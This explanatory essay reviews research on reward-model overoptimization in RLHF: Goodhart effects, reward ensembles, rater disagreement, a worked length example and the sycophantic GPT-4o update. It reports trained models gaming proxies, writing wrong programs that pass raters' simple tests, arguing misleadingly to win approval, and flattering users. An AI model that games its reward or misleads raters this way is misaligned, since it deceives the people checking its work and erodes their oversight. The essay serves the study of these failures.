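The starting policy has a score of 0. Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n peaks at α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 replies. Picking from more makes the result worse. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 replies, and its predictions held up when they tested it on up to 60,000.

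Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalizing divergence from the starting model worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

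### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Gao and colleagues discuss four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both follow bell curves. Among replies with proxy score x̂, the average gold score is

E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

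If both averages are 0 and the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Replies with a proxy score of 2 then have an average gold score of 1, and replies with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold score of 2. The gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but it keeps rising with more optimization, so noise of this kind can't explain why the gold score eventually falls in the experiments.

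Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces replies unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps. Causal Goodhart can also involve length. A proxy may reward length because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

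Overoptimization doesn't require raters who disagree. The gold model always gives the same reply the same score, and the higher-scoring reply is labeled as better whether the gap is 0.01 or 3. The researchers also tried drawing labels at random, which gave noisier results. A proxy trained on the labels of one perfectly consistent rater could therefore still go wrong under enough optimization, so evidence of overoptimization isn't evidence that the raters were careless or divided.

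The experiment also can't show whether the gold model's standard was the right one. The model was trained on labels from InstructGPT's contractors, and training reduced any differences among those labels to a single score per reply. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work. They mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. An experiment that treats the labels as the truth would count that as a success.

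### Random errors are not divided raters

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models, including a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels at random because human raters typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.

That is a fairly harsh test. Two raters who each differ from the gold model on a random quarter of pairs agree with each other on 62.5% of them (0.75² + 0.25²). Raters who agree 75% of the time would each differ from it on only about 15%.

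Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of reward models with different random starting points would resist overoptimization. They combined the scores of five models in three ways. Suppose the five models score one reply 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and all score another reply 2.5.

| How to combine the scores | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
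| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

Averaging picks the first reply because one model likes it far more than the others do. The two cautious rules pick the second.

In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with flipped labels. With flipped labels, averaging still led to overoptimization, but the cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small divergence penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

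So ensembles help a developer whose labels contain random mistakes. This doesn't show whether they help when raters are divided, because random flips, unlike real disagreements, don't depend on what the replies say. Enough extra labels would cancel out random flips but wouldn't remove a real minority view. Random flips also affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, whereas people mostly agree on the obvious ones.

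If an ensemble of five reward models is trained on a divided panel's labels, all five may learn the same average. Their close agreement would then suggest that the score is safe to optimize, when a score that is accurate for the panel as a whole could still be badly wrong for a minority of its members.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also simulates raters, and gives a reward less weight where three artificial raters disagree. In simple simulated tasks, it reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, which means earning a high proxy reward without achieving the true objective. The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where raters disagree more. With human raters, it would penalize replies just because people disagree about them, and it would miss a false citation that fools every rater.

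Choosing the reward model that best matches people's labels may not avoid the problem. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They built ten reward models from the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, then used each model in turn as the gold standard and the others as proxies. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the policy's success under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Accuracy was a useful guide, but proxies of similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. The same policy could also do well by one gold standard and less well by another. All ten models were trained on noisy copies of the same labels, so real groups of people could differ more.

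Random errors do matter in evaluation, because they make changes harder to detect. Suppose people really prefer a new model's replies to the old model's 60% of the time, but chance flips a quarter of their labels. The recorded win rate is then

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a true 60% would be two standard errors above an even split. If judgment errors halve that lead, to a recorded 55%, an equally convincing result needs a standard error of 2.5 points, which takes about 400 comparisons.

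Random rating errors pull a model's win rate toward 50%, but they can't push it past 50% unless they flip more than half the labels. If the win rate falls from 60% to 55%, the replies may have got worse, or the raters may have become less reliable. A fall to 40%, over enough comparisons, can't come from random error alone.

### Two groups who want different lengths

Disagreement over length shows how a dispute about the objective changes the result. Suppose a proxy gives longer replies higher scores without limit, so training makes replies steadily longer. Let v be the length of a reply, in units of 100 words. One group of raters, L, likes long replies, and another, S, likes short ones. Their utilities are

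L: 4v − v²/2

S: 2v − v²

| Length (v) | Group L | Group S | Average, 80% L and 20% S | Average, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | −3 | 5.4 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | −8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | −15 | 3.0 | −3.75 |

Replies start getting worse at 400 words for group L and at 100 words for group S. For the 80/20 panel the decline starts at 300 words, and for the evenly split panel at 200. In general, if a share w of the panel belongs to group L, the average peaks at

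v = (2 + 2w) / (2 − w)

All four curves rise and then fall while the proxy score keeps going up, as Gao and colleagues found. Two researchers who each saw only one curve, from different panels, would each report a definite point where overoptimization begins, but their points would differ even though the replies were the same and the raters equally careful.

Some claims about reply length don't depend on the panel. Both groups want longer replies up to 100 words and shorter ones past 400, so a 500-word reply is worse than a 400-word reply for any mixture of the two. Between 100 and 400 words, lengthening a reply helps one group at the other's expense, so whether 300 words is too long depends on the panel.

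The method of measurement matters too. Researchers usually ask which reply people prefer, and often compare every version with the same baseline. Suppose the 80/20 panel compares each version with a fixed 200-word reply, and everyone picks the reply they value more. Group L prefers anything between 200 and 600 words to the baseline, and group S prefers the baseline to anything longer. The win rate therefore stays at 80% from just over 200 words to just under 600, even though everybody likes the replies less and less past 400 words. If the panel compared the 500-word version directly with the 400-word one, everyone would choose the shorter reply.

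Researchers usually define the problem as if there were only one curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for the true objective, which is what developers want, and defines the proxy gap as r* minus the proxy reward. It describes reward hacking as optimization that favours outputs with a high proxy reward while r* gets worse. It argues that the gap arises partly because RLHF reduces diverse human values to a single number. But r* is also a single number, so if those values conflict, someone must have decided how to combine them. In the length example, each panel has a different r*, and so a different gap.

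Each view of the true objective therefore gives "overoptimized" its own meaning:

| View | A reply is overoptimized when | In the length example |
|---|---|---|
| There is one right answer | It is past the length that really is best | At least one group is wrong about the best length |
| Raters who disagree can each be right | It is getting worse from a particular person's standpoint | Past 100 words for S, past 400 for L |
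| A written standard or better-placed judge decides | It breaks the rule, or the judge would mark it down | Wherever the rule sets the limit, whatever the raters like |
| The objective is a group's combined judgment | It is past the peak for the chosen panel and rule | Past 300 words for the 80/20 panel, past 200 for the even one |
| There is often no settled preference | People turn against it however and whenever someone asks them | Possibly only well past 400 words |

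On some views, raters can be wrong even when they all agree. If both groups dislike long replies because the raters skip the safety warnings at the end, someone who believes in one right answer, or in a better-placed judge, can still call a 500-word reply the best. Perspectivists and people who rely on combined judgment would find it much harder to overrule everyone.

Choosing one panel also causes problems after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows mathematically that RLHF helps when the objective is stable and the reward is accurate. When users want different things, training on one fixed weighting makes the system less adaptable, and if the reward is wrong, training can amplify the error. A policy trained to write 300 words will seldom produce the 100-word reply that group S wants. A developer could keep a more varied policy and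 select replies for each user afterwards, but someone then has to select well. Gans finds that building the preference into the system can be better when acting on detailed predictions takes users too much effort.

### What happened when people did the judging

Results from gold models may not carry over to people. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, using a simulated figure that learns to stand, walk and run. A hand-written reward function chose the better of two movements in one condition, and a majority vote of 50 people decided each pair in the other.

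After the first round of feedback, the policies trained on people's labels did better than those trained on synthetic labels on all three tasks. The two kinds of label gave very similar results through most of the ten rounds, but after the last round the policies trained on people's labels had fallen behind. On a scale where 1 matches training directly on the hand-written reward, they averaged 0.61 for standing, against 0.96 for the synthetic labels. The gaps for walking (0.80 against 0.91) and running (0.53 against 0.60) were smaller.

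Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. In one clip, the figure that people had trained to walk was running, since both its feet were off the ground. However, the hand-written reward both produced the synthetic labels and graded the finished policies, so people with a slightly different idea of good standing would have lost points for it. On either explanation, gold models are a less reliable substitute for people late in training, when overoptimization is most likely. If raters make more errors as replies become harder to tell apart, a constant flip rate of 25% also misrepresents their errors.

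Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed overoptimization directly in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained several policies against the same reward model, letting some move much further from the starting model than others. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences. When the team instead optimized ROUGE, an older automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level.

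This is better evidence than a gold model can provide, but it still rests on one standard. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary "according to our judgments", trained the raters to apply that definition, and monitored how well they did. Raters agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The decline was therefore measured against the researchers' standard, as their raters applied it.

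The standard left several things open, including length. Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between a short summary and a complete one an arbitrary decision. Their models had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for this lowered people's preference for the best model's summaries by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

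A different panel might therefore have put the start of the decline somewhere else. It is much less likely to have seen no decline at all, since the most heavily optimized policies scored highly with the reward model while people liked them less. Stiennon and colleagues warn against using researchers' labels as the gold standard for tasks where people disagree. They suggest that developers include people from the affected groups in defining good behaviour and hire them as raters.

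### Approval without correctness

Human ratings can also fail as a measure. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a separate team, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), studied two tasks with checkable answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests. Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

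Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their work more often. One version of the reading task used a reward model trained for that task, and the other used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task | Rise in approval | Share of human verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
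| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people who judged the trained model did worse than chance. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible raters. Laziness doesn't explain it either, because raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. With so many raters making the same kind of error, a larger panel wouldn't have helped.

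In the programming experiment, students usually checked a program by running a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person and another, so by the usual measure it was a good stand-in for a human rater. After training, the model wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed all the students' own tests despite being wrong. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, but only the trained model's program passed every test the students had written.

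Correctness stayed about the same instead of falling, so most of this isn't strictly overoptimization. But it does show that approval can rise without any improvement in what people are supposed to be approving.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), makes the result harder to generalize. They found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the story, so they could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being true. The policy saw only the first few hundred words. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% lacked the information needed to answer. Without that information, a model can only learn to sound right. When they reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

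Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but showed the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning step must also have had some effect.

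Because the rerun used known correct answers, personal taste couldn't affect the result. But it covered only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. About a third of the programming prompts also exceeded the length limit, and they didn't rerun that task with a higher one. The original human results remain good evidence that a system that can't find the right answer can mislead people, but they are weak evidence that ordinary, competently run training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that it has already happened in products that learned from their users.

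### The GPT-4o update

In an early assessment of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show what user ratings do on their own.

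OpenAI's measurements before the launch conflicted. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had set up a test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users and launched, which it later said was the wrong call.

Whether the model was overoptimized depends on the standard. It was overoptimized by the standard of OpenAI's written Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, but apparently not by the standard of user approval in the trial. Someone who thinks users' wishes settle the question could ask what those users would have said a month later, because a flattering answer can please someone today and look worse after they have acted on it. OpenAI's first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reproduces, concedes that the company did not fully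 account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI published no figures for these measurements, so outsiders can't tell how many users liked the update or whether some groups disliked it from the start. The case against the update is still fairly strong, because validating doubts and urging impulsive actions would be failures by almost any standard except immediate approval. For a milder change, such as a warmer tone, the same conflict between users and testers would be much harder to settle.

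### What a claim of overoptimization should report

A convincing claim should first describe who the raters were, what instructions they had and how the researchers combined their labels. Reporting the number of comparisons isn't enough. Suppose 80% of a population belongs to group L in the length example, and a researcher recruits ten people at random. About a third of the time, seven or fewer of them will belong to L, and the decline will appear to start at about 260 words or earlier instead of 300. Thousands more comparisons from the same ten people wouldn't correct this.

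Researchers should also measure raters' consistency early and late in training by showing them some pairs twice. If a win rate falls from 60% to 55% while raters repeat their own labels less often, the replies may only have become harder to tell apart. If the raters are as consistent as before, the replies have probably got worse by their standard. Wen and colleagues deliberately showed each person each question only once, so that nobody could improve through practice. That was sensible, but it means we can't tell how much of each rater's error was momentary.

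Researchers should report results rater by rater, or at least group by group. Between 100 and 400 words, group L's approval rises while group S's falls, and an average shows neither change. Wen and colleagues' rater-by-rater figures show that a few people did not produce the whole effect. Researchers should also compare successive versions directly, since a fixed baseline can hide a decline that every rater has noticed.

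Finally, the claim needs a check from outside the panel wherever one exists, such as a known answer, a full set of tests or a source document. Without one, Wen and colleagues would have seen only that people preferred the trained models. Developers should also verify the check itself, as the missing stories showed, and keep it out of training. Wang and colleagues point out that a test of final answers gives full marks to a correct guess with invented reasoning, so a policy trained on it can learn to guess.

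Many replies can't be checked against a known right answer. Nobody can look up the right length for an answer about gold and silver necklaces, so a researcher who says that training has made it too long can only mean too long for particular people. If every group in a varied panel prefers the earlier, shorter version when comparing the two directly, the result doesn't depend on how the researcher weights the groups.
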